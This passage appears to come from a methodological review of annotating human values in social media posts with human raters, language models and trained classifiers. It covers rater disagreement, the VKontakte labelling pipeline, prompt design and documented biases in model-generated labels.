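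Because readers differed so much, Epstein and colleagues built a model that predicts how a particular person would rate a post. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o on 600 posts that raters had largely agreed on, using the average ratings as the correct answers. The resulting model predicts the consensus rating for any new post.

They then needed a short test to tell readers apart. In a separate study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all nineteen values, giving 570 post-value combinations. The team subtracted the average rating for each combination from each person's rating, which left only how that person differed from the group. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, reduced these differences to 25 patterns that accounted for 86% of the variation. This is a smaller reduction than it seems, because 51 people can differ from their average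 in at most 50 independent ways. For each pattern, the team took the combination that showed it most strongly and turned it into a question, such as how far the plates post reflects hedonism. All the raters in the main study answered these 25 questions.

In the last step, the team trained a random forest for each value. Each forest averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. It uses the consensus model's scores for a post and one reader's 25 answers to predict that reader's rating. For example, the consensus model might give the disability post a 2 for humility, and the forest could raise this to 4 for someone whose answers resemble those of people who often see humility in such posts.

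On 1,496 posts kept out of the training, the personalized predictions had an average correlation of .334 with the reader's actual ratings. The reported gain of 66% is relative to the agreement between two people, which was .201. Most of that gain came from training on the consensus, which had already raised the correlation to .294, while personalizing with the 25 answers added only .040.

Comparing a model with another person also favors the model. Two people's ratings both contain slips and hasty guesses, while a model trained on many ratings averages out such errors in its own. The average of several raters has the same advantage over a single rater. So the result doesn't mean that the model understands a reader better than a friend would.

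The forests were tested on new posts, but they had learned from the same people's ratings of other posts, so it is uncertain how well the 25 questions would work for someone whose ratings they had not seen. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and a current one would probably start from a higher score, but a model that gives everyone the same label still cannot fully agree with both of two readers who disagree.

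### Disagreement as noise or as information

Most annotation projects collect several labels for each text and keep the majority label or the average. This works well when a text has a right answer and people's mistakes are unrelated. If each of five readers is right 70% of the time, their majority will be right about 84% of the time. Averaging also helped with the ratings of X posts, where people agreed more with the average of the other raters than with any one of them.

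Raters could also easily have made mistakes. They spent about an hour on the training, the 30 posts, the 25 extra questions and some questions about themselves, which left less than two minutes per post. A researcher comparing two parties also needs one score for each speech, because if the score changed with every reader, nobody could tell whether the parties differed.

The opposing view, perspectivism, is that variation between annotators is meaningful. Its best evidence is that the variation follows a pattern. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and both kinds of security, Epstein and colleagues found that how strongly people held a value partly predicted whether they saw it in a post. Tiredness and carelessness would not produce this link. Personalization also helped men and Republicans more than other raters, which suggests that the consensus had represented their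 readings less well.

A person's answers to 25 questions improved predictions of how they rated other posts, but only from .294 to .334. The answers could not have helped if disagreement between raters were pure noise, so some of it is stable, though most remains unexplained. Asking the same people to rate the same posts again a few weeks later would help separate stable disagreement from noise, because someone who changes their answer may never have had a settled reading.

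Majority labels remove stable disagreements between raters along with the noise. Suppose ten raters read each of two posts. None sees tradition in the first, but four, all regular churchgoers, see it strongly in the second. The majority label is "absent" for both, so a model trained on these labels learns to treat the churchgoers' reading as wrong. If they are outvoted on every such post, the corpus will seem to contain much less tradition than they would find in it. Hiring more raters in the same proportions won't help. Averages keep a little more information, but an average of 2 out of 6 could mean that everyone saw a little tradition or that a third of the raters saw a great deal.

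Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whose truth is it anyway?* that agreement can mislead as well. Annotators may agree because a text is clear, or because they have similar backgrounds and all miss the same thing. A high kappa among five students from one department could have either cause. Disagreement may come from a mistake or from an annotator's politics, but the text may also support more than one reading.

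Van der Velden and colleagues tested some of these possibilities with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. They asked participants to identify a party's position on an issue, which is simpler than identifying a value. Some sentences were explicit, such as one in which Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult. Others were vague, such as one in which they say only that many immigrants are crossing the border. Nearly everyone identified the explicit positions correctly. Most people still inferred a position from the vague sentences, usually opposition.

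Raters' distance from the party on the left–right scale had almost no effect on how often they identified its position correctly, and its effects on vague sentences were small and differed between the countries. Van der Velden and colleagues conclude that people who knew more about politics were more likely to supply the position a vague sentence left out. Their answers are wrong under a strict codebook, because the sentence about the border states no policy, but they may well understand the party correctly.

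How to handle disagreement therefore depends on what a study measures. Coders applying an expert's definition should discuss the texts they disagree on, then correct the mistake or rewrite the rule that caused the disagreement. A study of readers' perceptions should keep every rating, report how widely the ratings vary and describe the readers. Van der Velden and colleagues advise researchers to survey their annotators for this reason.

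### Whether posts reveal the values people hold

Readers could all agree about a post and still be wrong about its writer. To find out how often this happens, researchers collect both texts and questionnaires from the same people.

Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, asked 767 people online to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about what they had done in the past week. Participants also completed the Schwartz Value Survey. Software then grouped words that tended to appear together in the values essays into sixteen themes, such as faith, work and honesty. These themes matched the survey in sensible ways. People who wrote about religion tended to score higher on tradition, and people who wrote about honesty scored higher on benevolence. But the links were weak, with many accounting for only 1% to 4% of the differences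 between people.

One participant wrote about working hard, making money honestly and staying positive. Words from the work theme made up 4.8% of the essay, compared with an average of 1.1%. Yet the participant's survey score for achievement was almost exactly the average of their own answers. The essay and the survey may both be accurate, since by achievement Schwartz means success in the eyes of others, and people can value hard work without caring much about that.

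Boyd and colleagues concluded that questionnaires give an inadequate picture of people's values. Their main evidence came from the essays about the past week, which contained 27 themes, such as chores, gaming and family care. The themes in the values essays were related to 14 of these, and the survey scores to only 6. The team found a similar advantage for text in the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users.

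This comparison favours text, however. People who like writing about their families will probably do so in both essays, whatever they value most. In the Facebook analysis, the team removed words that appeared in both sets of themes, which deals with part of this problem. Sixteen themes also have more chances to match something than ten survey scores, and the team measured what people wrote about their behaviour, not the behaviour itself. The study is a good reason not to treat questionnaire answers as the truth about someone, but a weaker reason to trust text instead.

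Ponizovskiy and colleagues later applied their Personal Values Dictionary to the same essays and to Facebook updates. In the essays, seven of the ten values correlated with the matching survey score, at .12 to .31. On Facebook, where nobody had asked people to write about values, six did, at .10 to .16. A correlation of .16 means the text accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people's survey scores. Power, security and conformity did not correlate reliably with their survey scores in either collection.

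Some of the mismatches suggest that people choose what to express. In the essays, words about benevolence were more closely related to valuing conformity than to valuing benevolence, and words about power and security were most closely related to valuing self-direction. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that people expect each other to profess kindness, while it takes some independence to write openly about wanting power.

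The team also checked whether the dictionary could recover each person's ranking of the ten values. The average correlation with the survey was .41 for the essays and .33 for Facebook. But most people rank the values similarly, so even a program that guessed the same typical order for everyone would do fairly well. Once the team removed this shared pattern, the correlations fell to .20 and .10. In an earlier study the team cites, people who knew someone well reached .66 on the same measure.

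The instability of the dictionary's scores explains some of this gap. When Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared bloggers' adjusted scores from one year to the next, the average correlation was only .32. In standard measurement theory, a score with that reliability can't have a correlation above about .57, the square root of .32, with any other measure. The correlations with the survey are far below this limit.

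Later studies have not produced very different results. Fischer and colleagues, who found that life stories matched questionnaires only weakly, also had 150 people write stories in response to ambiguous material, and the average correlation with questionnaires was .01. Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, translated the dictionary into Chinese and report meaningful correlations with questionnaires among 230 people. They left out words with undesirable meanings, such as "violence", so their scores are not strictly comparable with the English ones.

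A language model might do better than a word list. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried one on private conversations in *AI and My Values*. Twenty people exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month, and a language model then used the messages to predict their answers to a 57-item questionnaire. The predictions matched the real answers moderately well, but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Thirteen of the twenty came away convinced that AI can understand human values, but this is poor evidence of accuracy, since a description close to the average person can feel personal. Participants also complained that the model read too much into what they happened to mention.

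Better models can therefore narrow the gap between text scores and questionnaires, but part of the gap comes from what people choose to write. Fischer and colleagues ask whether text scores should have to match questionnaires at all, and Ponizovskiy and colleagues propose treating references to values as evidence in their own right. This approach is reasonable for studying what texts express, but it doesn't help someone who wants to say what the writers value.

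Ponizovskiy and colleagues also argue that weak correlations are good enough for comparing groups, because small signals add up over a lot of text. This is true only if both groups express the values they hold in the same way, which probably isn't the case for men and women in their own results. Women usually rate universalism as more important than men do in surveys, but they referred to it less in the texts. The team suspects that public discussions of broad social issues are less welcoming to women. Treating those texts as evidence of held values would get the difference between men and women backwards, and collecting more texts wouldn't fix the error. A study that compares what groups value needs questionnaires from at least some of the writers in each group.

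## Labelling a large corpus step by step

Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, measured which of Schwartz's ten values people express on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. They studied the posts rather than the people who wrote them, so they did not need questionnaires from the writers. Their March 2026 study is worth following from start to finish because it reports figures for nearly every step, including some unfavourable results.

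### From a million user IDs to a million posts

The team began with one million random user IDs. Most led to private, deleted or empty accounts, but 155,629 led to public profiles with visible text. Between August 2022 and January 2025 the team downloaded every post on these profiles, some from as early as 2007. They collected every post rather than searching for words such as "family" or "freedom" because a search, though quicker, finds only the wording a researcher thinks of in advance.

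| Posts kept | Posts | Users |
|---|---|---|
| All text posts on the public profiles | 7,498,657 | 155,629 |
| With Cyrillic letters and at least two words | 5,561,547 | 122,668 |
| Without spam and posts by organizations | 3,583,536 | 103,242 |
| Expressing a value or about politics | 1,105,085 | 53,606 |

Random IDs give each account the same chance of entering the sample, but accounts with more posts have more weight in the results. Users in the final dataset had written a mean of 20.6 posts and a median of 3, so the less active half wrote at most 7% of the posts.

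To remove spam, the team first wrote rules that caught repeated phrases and duplicated passages, which are typical of adverts and messages that VKontakte apps post automatically. They then trained a classifier on the posts the rules had caught, to find similar ones the rules had missed. This removed almost two million posts.

Milkova and Rudnev left out adverts because readers know that an advert is not a personal statement. But adverts also express values, so a study of what users are exposed to would have a reason to keep them. The filter did not target bots or coordinated political accounts, so some of the remaining posts may be propaganda.

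### Filtering for any value at all

Many personal posts express no value, so labelling all 3.6 million for ten values would waste money. The team therefore trained a small classifier to decide first whether a post expressed any value. To provide training examples, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, labelled 5,035 posts three times each. Paid online crowd workers also labelled each post three times. Three experts labelled a test set, and the team compared the majority labels from GPT-3.5 and from the crowd workers with the experts' majority labels.

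| Labellers | Kappa within the group | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | .53 | Reference | Reference | Reference |
| Crowd workers | .44 | .64 | .65 | .65 |
| GPT-3.5, three runs | .95 | .56 | .76 | .65 |

GPT-3.5 gave almost the same labels on every run, but it matched the experts no better than the crowd did. A high kappa between runs of one model shows only that its labels are consistent, because the model can repeat the same mistake on every run.

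The crowd workers and GPT-3.5 had equal F1 scores but made different mistakes. The workers often overlooked values in posts about politics, pride in one's children and the enjoyment of life. GPT-3.5 tended to find values in promotional text and stock inspirational phrases. To combine the two sources, the team kept GPT-3.5's label unless the workers agreed unanimously that the post expressed no value. They required unanimity because the workers missed too many real cases for a majority vote to be reliable. For example, if GPT-3.5 found a value in a gym's slogan, three rejections would overrule it but two would not.

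The team reports that the combined labels were more accurate and stable than those from either source alone. But the rule only lets the crowd remove values, and GPT-3.5 had missed about a quarter of the posts in which the experts saw one. Letting a unanimous crowd add values too might have recovered some of these posts at no extra cost.

The classifier trained on these labels reached an F1 of .77. The team designed it to keep doubtful posts, since these could still be labelled as expressing no value in a later step, but posts dropped here could not be recovered. The classifier kept 1,040,505 posts.

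Experts who reviewed the results judged that political posts were also worth keeping. The team searched a random set of 84,025 posts for military slang and the names of leaders and countries, checked the matches by hand and confirmed 1,808 as political. A second classifier, trained on this set, reached an F1 of .82. It added 64,580 posts that the value filter had rejected, about 6% of the final dataset. Political posts probably mention power and security more often than other posts do, so adding them would make these values more common in the dataset.

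### Asking a model about ten values

The team switched to GPT-4 for the main labels. They took 20,000 of the filtered posts and had GPT-4 decide, five times per post, whether each of the ten values was present, which produced a million yes/no answers. A researcher has to decide what the prompt should contain before collecting so many answers.

Researchers must choose how much to explain in the prompt. Definitions guard against everyday readings of words such as "benevolence", but more text is not always better. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) compared bare labels with explained ones on two social science tasks and found that accuracy did not rise steadily with more relevant context.

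The most useful additions are probably rules for cases that readers dispute. A prompt in *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) defines all nineteen of Schwartz's narrower values and adds that a value counts whether the sentence describes it as attained or constrained. Under this rule, a complaint about losing one's freedom and a celebration of freedom both express self-direction. Without it, a model could reasonably either apply that label to the complaint or leave it off.

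Researchers must also choose whether to ask about one value at a time or all of them together. Separate questions keep each decision simple and let researchers change one definition without affecting the others. A joint question costs less and lets the labeller compare neighbouring values.

Milkova and Rudnev tried both formats with human experts. In the first round, three experts answered a yes/no question about one value for 200 posts, then repeated this with new posts for each of the other values. Their average kappa was only .30, and for conformity it was .09. In the second round, three other experts read 1,000 posts and could assign several values to each. The average kappa across the ten values rose to .49. The experts and posts also changed between rounds, so the format may not explain the whole improvement. It may still have helped, because someone asked only about conformity can't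 assign a post about religious duty to a different value, and may say yes instead.

For models the difference may be smaller. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) compared asking a separate yes/no question for each label with asking for all the labels in one structured answer. On labels such as "trustworthy" and "joyful", neither format was consistently better for the two models tested both ways, and the F1 scores differed by .05 at most. These labels overlap less than tradition and conformity do, so a study of neighbouring values should still test both formats on its own texts.

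The model can answer with a category or a score, and a score can separate a passing mention from a passionate appeal. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model used a scale of 0 to 6 to rate 4,503 of the posts that Epstein and colleagues had collected from X. Its typical error against the average human rating was 1.45, compared with 1.74 for a single annotator. This measure gives large errors extra weight, so it favours a model that avoids extreme scores, even if the model fails to pick out the posts that express a value most strongly.

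Yes/no labels are easier for people to check, and models may also handle them better. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking for numbers made models less accurate and less likely to follow the required format.

The final choice is how many posts to send at once. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) argues for putting several texts in one prompt, so that the instructions are paid for once per prompt instead of once per text. However, one post can then affect the label of the next. The VKontakte team also sent posts in batches, but regrouped and reordered them for every run. If a post's label depended on its neighbours, the five runs would tend to disagree about it.

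### Turning five runs into a soft label

Suppose GPT-4 detects the value "tradition" in a post in three runs out of five. A majority vote would record a yes, as if all five runs had detected it. A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 that preserves some of this uncertainty. The obvious choice is the share of runs that detected the value, here 0.6.

The team tried training the classifier on these shares but dropped them because the resulting predictions were middling and did not separate clear cases from weak ones well. Instead, they compared several cut-offs with the experts' majority in the first round, averaging the results over the ten values.

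| GPT-4 runs that must find the value | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | .44 | .89 | .57 |
| At least four of five | .53 | .80 | .62 |
| All five | .58 | .59 | .55 |

Requiring at least four of the five runs to find a value gave the best balance, so the team assigned 1.0 when four or five runs found the value, 0.6 when three did and 0 when two or fewer did. These three labels keep less information than the share of runs that found the value, since a value found in two runs gets the same label as one found in none.

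Even a label of 1.0 is far from certain. The experts' majority rejected almost half of the values that at least four runs had found. Some of these rejections reflect low agreement among the experts in that round, but GPT-4 also clearly tended to assign values too often. For universalism, it found every post that the experts had marked, but only 19% of its majority labels matched theirs.

Five runs also test only how stable the labels are when the same instructions are repeated. The team varied the random seed and the order of the posts but kept the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, at a low .1, and the procedure did not call for rewording the prompt. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) cites a case in which a model's accuracy ranged from .036 to .804 depending on the prompt's capitals, spaces and separators. It recommends running several prompts that mean the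 same thing and taking the majority label. Using a different wording in each of the five runs would probably reveal more than repeating the same one.

### Training a smaller classifier

Labelling all 1.1 million posts this way would have taken 55 million answers from GPT-4. The team instead used the 20,000 labelled posts to train a smaller classifier, which labelled the rest. In *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Törnberg (2024) suggests this for very large corpora because such classifiers are fast and can run on an ordinary laptop.

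The classifier learns to predict a probability near .6 for a post with that label, and near 1 where the runs agreed. After training, it gives every new post ten probabilities, one per value.

The team compared seven classifiers on 4,000 further posts labelled by GPT-4. XLM-RoBERTa-large, which was trained on text in many languages, did best with an F1 of .71, although two others scored .69. The study also reports a macro-F1 of .83 for this model, which averages its scores for "present" and "absent". "Absent" is easier to predict correctly when most values are missing from most posts, so this figure is not comparable with macro-F1 scores from studies that average only across values.

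The .71 measures how well the classifier reproduces GPT-4's labels. Against the second group of experts, the classifier and GPT-4 both had an overall F1 of .53, though the classifier did not do as well as GPT-4 on every value.

| Value | Kappa among experts | GPT-4 against experts (F1) | Classifier against experts (F1) | Share of the 1.1 million posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | .44 | .43 | .40 | 42.7% |
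| Benevolence | .75 | .75 | .78 | 30.1% |
| Stimulation | .38 | .38 | .34 | 23.5% |
| Hedonism | .60 | .34 | .37 | 12.8% |
| Universalism | .46 | .42 | .34 | 12.5% |
| Achievement | .54 | .65 | .60 | 12.3% |
| Security | .48 | .48 | .39 | 10.5% |
| Tradition | .62 | .43 | .48 | 10.2% |
| Conformity | .27 | .37 | .24 | 8.9% |
| Power | .39 | .34 | .21 | 7.7% |

The classifier scored .13 lower than GPT-4 on both power and conformity. Both values are rare, so the classifier had few examples to learn from. A researcher who cares mainly about a rare value could add more posts that express it to the training set, or have the language model directly label every post likely to express it. Direct labelling also makes more sense for a corpus of a few thousand texts, where training a classifier adds a source of error and saves little.

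Milkova and Rudnev argue that GPT-4 and the experts differed mostly where the experts differed among themselves. This fits the results for benevolence and conformity, but not for hedonism or tradition, where the experts agreed quite well and GPT-4 still matched them poorly. Ambiguity in the posts therefore cannot fully explain the differences.

### A lean towards Openness to Change

The team also looked for posts to which GPT-4 and the experts had assigned entirely different domains out of Schwartz's four broad ones. In most of these cases, GPT-4 had chosen Openness to Change, which here covers self-direction, stimulation and hedonism. It assigned this domain to about 10% of the posts that the experts had placed under Conservation and to 10% of those under Self-Transcendence. The classifier did so for 16% and 12%, respectively. Most other kinds of mismatch were much rarer.

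The experts and GPT-4 disagreed about posts on wanting to be healthy, which the experts read as a wish for security and GPT-4 apparently treated as self-improvement. GPT-4 also seemed to treat posts about exhaustion or enduring hard times as personal growth, while the experts saw people trying to keep their lives stable. The experts read posts about longing for a close conversation or staying loyal to someone as care for others, but GPT-4 treated them as self-reflection.

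The team describes GPT-4's labels as a coherent alternative reading rather than random noise. That may be fair for a single post, since a reader could see both security and self-direction in a resolution to get fit. Over a million posts, though, consistently favouring one reading inflates the totals for one group of values and lowers them for others.

Combining the ten values into the four domains raised GPT-4's F1 against the experts from .53 to .64 and the classifier's from .53 to .63, because confusing two neighbouring values in the same domain no longer counts as a mistake. This is a good option when the research question doesn't depend on the finer distinctions, but it can't correct the lean towards Openness to Change, which involves errors between domains.

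### Which values the posts expressed

Among the posts that passed the filters, self-direction was the most common value, at 43%, followed by benevolence and stimulation. Power and conformity were the least common. Users told each other to have their own opinions and make their own plans, and they wrote affectionate messages to children, parents and partners. Self-direction appeared in about 13% of all 3.6 million personal posts.

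The 43% figure is probably too high, even for the filtered posts. The classifier's average probability for self-direction was 35%, and GPT-4 had found self-direction in at least three runs for 33% of the training posts. The 43% comes from counting every post above a cut-off that the team chose to maximize F1. Such a cut-off gives a good balance between false alarms and misses, but it may not produce the right total.

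In surveys, Russians also rate benevolence and self-direction near the top and power and conformity near the bottom. But they rate security highly and stimulation low, while stimulation was common in the posts and security was not. Milkova and Rudnev suggest that people don't always write most about what matters most to them. This is plausible, but a classifier that mistakes Conservation for Openness to Change would produce the same reversal. Having experts label a few hundred random posts for these two values would help decide between the explanations.

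The team also examined which values appeared together. Power and security had the strongest correlation (.55), often appearing together in posts that praised national leaders and called for the country's defence. Self-direction and benevolence rarely appeared together (−.46). The team's map of all ten values, based on these correlations, closely resembled Schwartz's circle.

Universalism was the main exception. It appeared near the Conservation values, correlating .36 with security and .33 with tradition. Some posts combined a plea for peace with concern for family and country, and others presented military defence as protection for everyone. The team's explanation is that Russia has few civic institutions that promote universalism, so people express it through family and religion. The idea deserves further study, but the models also labelled universalism badly. If GPT-4 tended to label patriotic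 appeals as universalism, the correlations would look much the same.

The corpus also has gaps. The team collected it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the authorities were prosecuting people for social media posts. Users whose opinions were dangerous to express had good reason to delete their posts, make their accounts private or leave VKontakte.

### Calibrating the prompt

Milkova and Rudnev revised their method in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (June 2026). They compared language models, prompts and instruction languages, and found that different models interpreted the values differently. They then calibrated the prompt by studying the errors it produced, rewriting the instructions to prevent them and running it again. For example, if a model kept labelling posts about health as self-direction, a researcher could add to the prompt that a wish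 to stay well counts as security.

Calibration reduced the number of wrongly assigned values and brought the labels closer to the experts'. The researchers also turned recurring errors into rules for choosing which posts experts should check. This uses the experts' time better than checking posts at random, though only a random sample can show how common the errors are. They kept the final step from March, which was to train a classifier on soft labels.

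In their March paper, the researchers stressed that when GPT-4 disagreed with an expert, its reading could be just as reasonable. In their June paper, they still accepted that a post can have several plausible readings, but argued that definitions based on theory can rule some out. The later position is better suited to a study of Schwartz's values.

### Choosing a model and a prompt for another project

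GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, and a team starting today would use a better model. McLaren and colleagues provide evidence on how to choose one. They tested six open models, which anyone can download and run, on four tasks with human labels: approval of proposals in EU Council debates, the tone of economic news, the topics of speeches in New Zealand's parliament, and whether speeches in the European Parliament make the effects of climate change seem near or distant.

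The choice of model mattered most. Average F1 scores differed by more than .15 between the best and worst models, and a different model scored highest on each task. A model's size was a poor guide to its score or its energy use. GPT OSS, the smallest of the six with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tied for the best average. DeepSeek R1 used about twenty times as much energy as Llama 3.1, although both have 70 billion parameters.

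McLaren and colleagues tested three common pieces of prompting advice: giving the model a role (such as expert annotator), including solved examples, and telling it to think step by step. Each helped in some cases and hurt in others. Törnberg recommends giving the model a role and says the other two can help. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists all three among its "quick wins".

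| Common advice | A case where it helped | A case where it hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Use a larger model | Gemma 3 improved with size before levelling off | DeepSeek R1 did best with 8 billion parameters and worse at every larger size |
| Add solved examples | DeepSeek R1 on climate speeches: .39 to .68 | GPT OSS on average: down about .04 |
| Give the model an expert role | DeepSeek R1 improved on average | Llama 3.1 on climate speeches: .57 to .23 |
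| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.1 on climate speeches: .57 to .64 | DeepSeek R1 on economic news: .71 to .47 |

Examples could make labels worse because they lengthen the prompt without adding much to a good definition. Several models did slightly worse with examples on the topic task, where the prompt already explained eight categories. Step-by-step instructions may lead a model to change a correct first answer, and some newer models reason before answering even without such instructions.

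These results are stronger evidence against general rules than for the exact size of any effect. The team ran each set-up only once, with settings that allowed some randomness, so a change of .04 could be chance. The largest changes came from the climate task, where two of the three questions applied to only about 112 and 45 sentences. None of the tasks involved Schwartz's values. Still, advice that works for one model and fails for another needs testing before use.

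McLaren and colleagues suggest testing the most important choices first. A team should start by picking two or three model families that it can afford to run. Published rankings can't replace testing, so it should try each one without examples in the prompt on a few hundred texts that people have labelled. It should keep the best model and then see whether adding examples helps. It should try roles and step-by-step instructions last, and only if the labels are still not good enough.

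The choice between an open and a closed model depends on hardware, reproducibility and privacy as well as accuracy. Closed models, which run on a company's servers, need no special hardware and are often stronger. But Törnberg warns that companies tend to withdraw old versions fairly quickly, after which nobody can repeat the labelling. Researchers can keep an open model on their own computers, which also helps protect sensitive posts. The VKontakte team used closed models but released its trained classifiers, so others can label new posts in the same way even when they can no longer reproduce the original GPT labels.

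If a team tries twenty prompts on the same 300 posts and keeps the one that scores best, that prompt's score will be partly due to luck. The choice of set-up can also change a study's conclusions. McLaren and colleagues therefore advise setting aside some labelled texts until every decision is final, and reporting the score on those. A team that doesn't want to tune anything can give the model the same codebook as the human coders and leave it unchanged.

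## How models' biases distort the labels

Even if a team chooses its model and prompt carefully, 85% agreement with human labels on held-out texts does not show whether the other 15% are differential errors, which fall mainly on one group or topic. Such errors can come from a name in the text, the language of the corpus or the training that makes a model inoffensive, among other sources.

### Party names, famous names and dialect

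In 2018, the political scientists Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer tested whether human coders judge a political statement by the party they think it came from. They took 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos, removed every clue to the party, and then added party names at random. One coder might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", while another read the same sentence with "We Social Democrats". Ten coders decided whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. They gave more positive labels when a statement named the Greens and more negative ones when it named the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

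In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. Each model labelled five versions of every statement, one with each of the four party names and one with no party name. The table shows how the names changed the models' labels, in percentage points.

| Party named | Effect on human coders | Models' positive labels | Models' negative labels |
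|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | More positive | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats | None detected | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | None detected | Slightly fewer | Slightly more |
| Freedom Party | More negative | −15.9 | +17.2 |

A study that used these models to compare the Greens with the Freedom Party would find a gap of about 30 points in positive statements even if both parties had published the same sentences.

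Vallejo Vera and Driggers attribute the effect to the training data. If the Freedom Party's name mostly appears there near hostile remarks about immigrants, the name alone makes a negative label more likely. Two further results fit this explanation. First, the names mattered a great deal when the statement was vague. Among statements that GPT-4o had labelled neutral, adding the Social Democrats' name turned 18% positive and none negative, while human coders changed their labels about equally often in each direction. Second, on 200 statements about less divisive subjects, where few people would expect the parties to differ, the models did not favour any party.

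When instructed to ignore the party, the models leaned even further towards positive labels for the Greens and the Social Democrats.

A party name can also be legitimate evidence of what a statement means. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which is friendly from one party and threatening from another. A study of how voters understand political speech should leave the name in, because voters know who is speaking. But researchers studying whether parties differ should remove it, since otherwise the labels they compare will partly depend on the party's name.

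Current models may rely less on names when the text is clear. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared the names of 995 celebrities, then asked three models from autumn 2026 for each person's occupation, age and country. No model gave the celebrity's details when the text contradicted them. When the text left out the occupation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that they could not determine it, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17% of the time. For example, it concluded that a person named Sheryl Crow was an entertainer from a sentence saying that she liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden.

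Nearly all the details that GPT-5.6 Luna added were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not have revealed the problem. Warning the model that inaccurate annotators would be removed from the project raised the rate to about 26%. Replacing the name with a placeholder reduced it to zero, as did reminding the model that the person might only share a celebrity's name. Wang and Song tested facts rather than values, but many political posts contain little evidence of the writer's values, and a model could fill that gap with what it associates with a well-known name.

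A person's name can change how a model labels a text about them, and dialect can have a larger effect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, changed only the first name in 211 short biographies and asked 19 models yes/no questions about the person. The models labeled the person self-disciplined 6 percentage points less often when the name was typical of Black Americans than when it was typical of white Americans. Most other gaps were smaller, and only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant, though many of the gaps ran in the same direction in nearly every model.

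Törnberg then gave the models 35 short texts, each written with the same content in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The models labeled the AAVE versions professional 77 percentage points less often and angry 15 points more often. The first gap is partly a matter of definition, since many people use "professional" to mean formal, but that doesn't explain the gap in anger.

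### Unfamiliar speakers and settings

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) studies 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees from Myanmar and their Bangladeshi neighbours described their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had labelled each answer in 789 of these interviews. Some of the 19 codes in the comparison are close to values, including one for religious aspirations, such as memorizing the Quran, and one for secular aspirations, such as living with dignity.

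The team tested GPT-3.5-turbo and two 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, the base model and a "chat" model trained further on human preferences. The prompts contained a detailed definition of the code and four solved examples with reasons. For comparison, the team used the sociologists' labels to train a small classifier for each code.

| Method | Average F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
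| Small trained classifiers | .542 | .969 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | .414 | .909 |
| Llama 2 | .290 | .854 |
| Llama 2 chat | .274 | .851 |

Accuracy was high for every method because most codes are absent from most answers. The language models assigned most codes too often, and the excess was much larger for some codes than for others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, but in GPT-3.5's labels the ratio was about 3. Those labels would therefore make the population appear much more secular than the sociologists' labels do.

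Ashwin and colleagues then tested whether the errors depended on who was speaking. For each code, they used a regression to predict the errors from the person's refugee status, sex, education, income, experience of trauma and other characteristics. If the errors were random, these characteristics would not predict them. They predicted the language models' errors for many of the 19 codes, but the small classifiers' errors for only one.

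These errors changed the findings. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions more often than their Bangladeshi neighbours did, but that difference disappeared in GPT-3.5's labels. GPT-3.5's labels also indicated that parents had lower ambitions for sons, which the sociologists' labels did not support.

Ashwin and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too little about communities like those interviewed, so a model relies on patterns from elsewhere. For example, "By the grace of Allah" may express a religious hope or just be the customary way to mention the future, and a reader needs to know the speakers to tell which. The models were also given English machine translations of the interviews, which may have removed some clues.

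Ashwin and colleagues argue for small classifiers because researchers need expert labels anyway to find out whether a language model is biased, and may as well train a classifier on them. They first called a trained classifier "probably preferable", but in the 2025 version, which also covers Llama 3, they say that it may be preferable.

The argument is good for a large project with one fixed codebook but weaker for a small one, because checking a model can take fewer labels than training a classifier. The classifiers also had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on labels from the same sociologists who supplied the correct answers. GPT-3.5 scored far below GPT-5 in Asirvatham and colleagues' tests, so it is a poor guide to current models. Ashwin and colleagues expect the problem to persist as models improve, which is still only a prediction. A higher average score would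 not refute it, because a model can make fewer mistakes and still make most of them about refugees.

### Alignment training and contentious text

After training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on human ratings, with people rating helpful replies high and offensive ones low. This alignment training could make the model label fewer posts hateful, if doing so resembles the accusations that raters marked down. But if raters also rewarded replies that condemn abuse, the model could apply the label to any post containing a crude word. The training could also favour the label "neutral" on subjects like abortion, where a noncommittal reply is least likely to offend.

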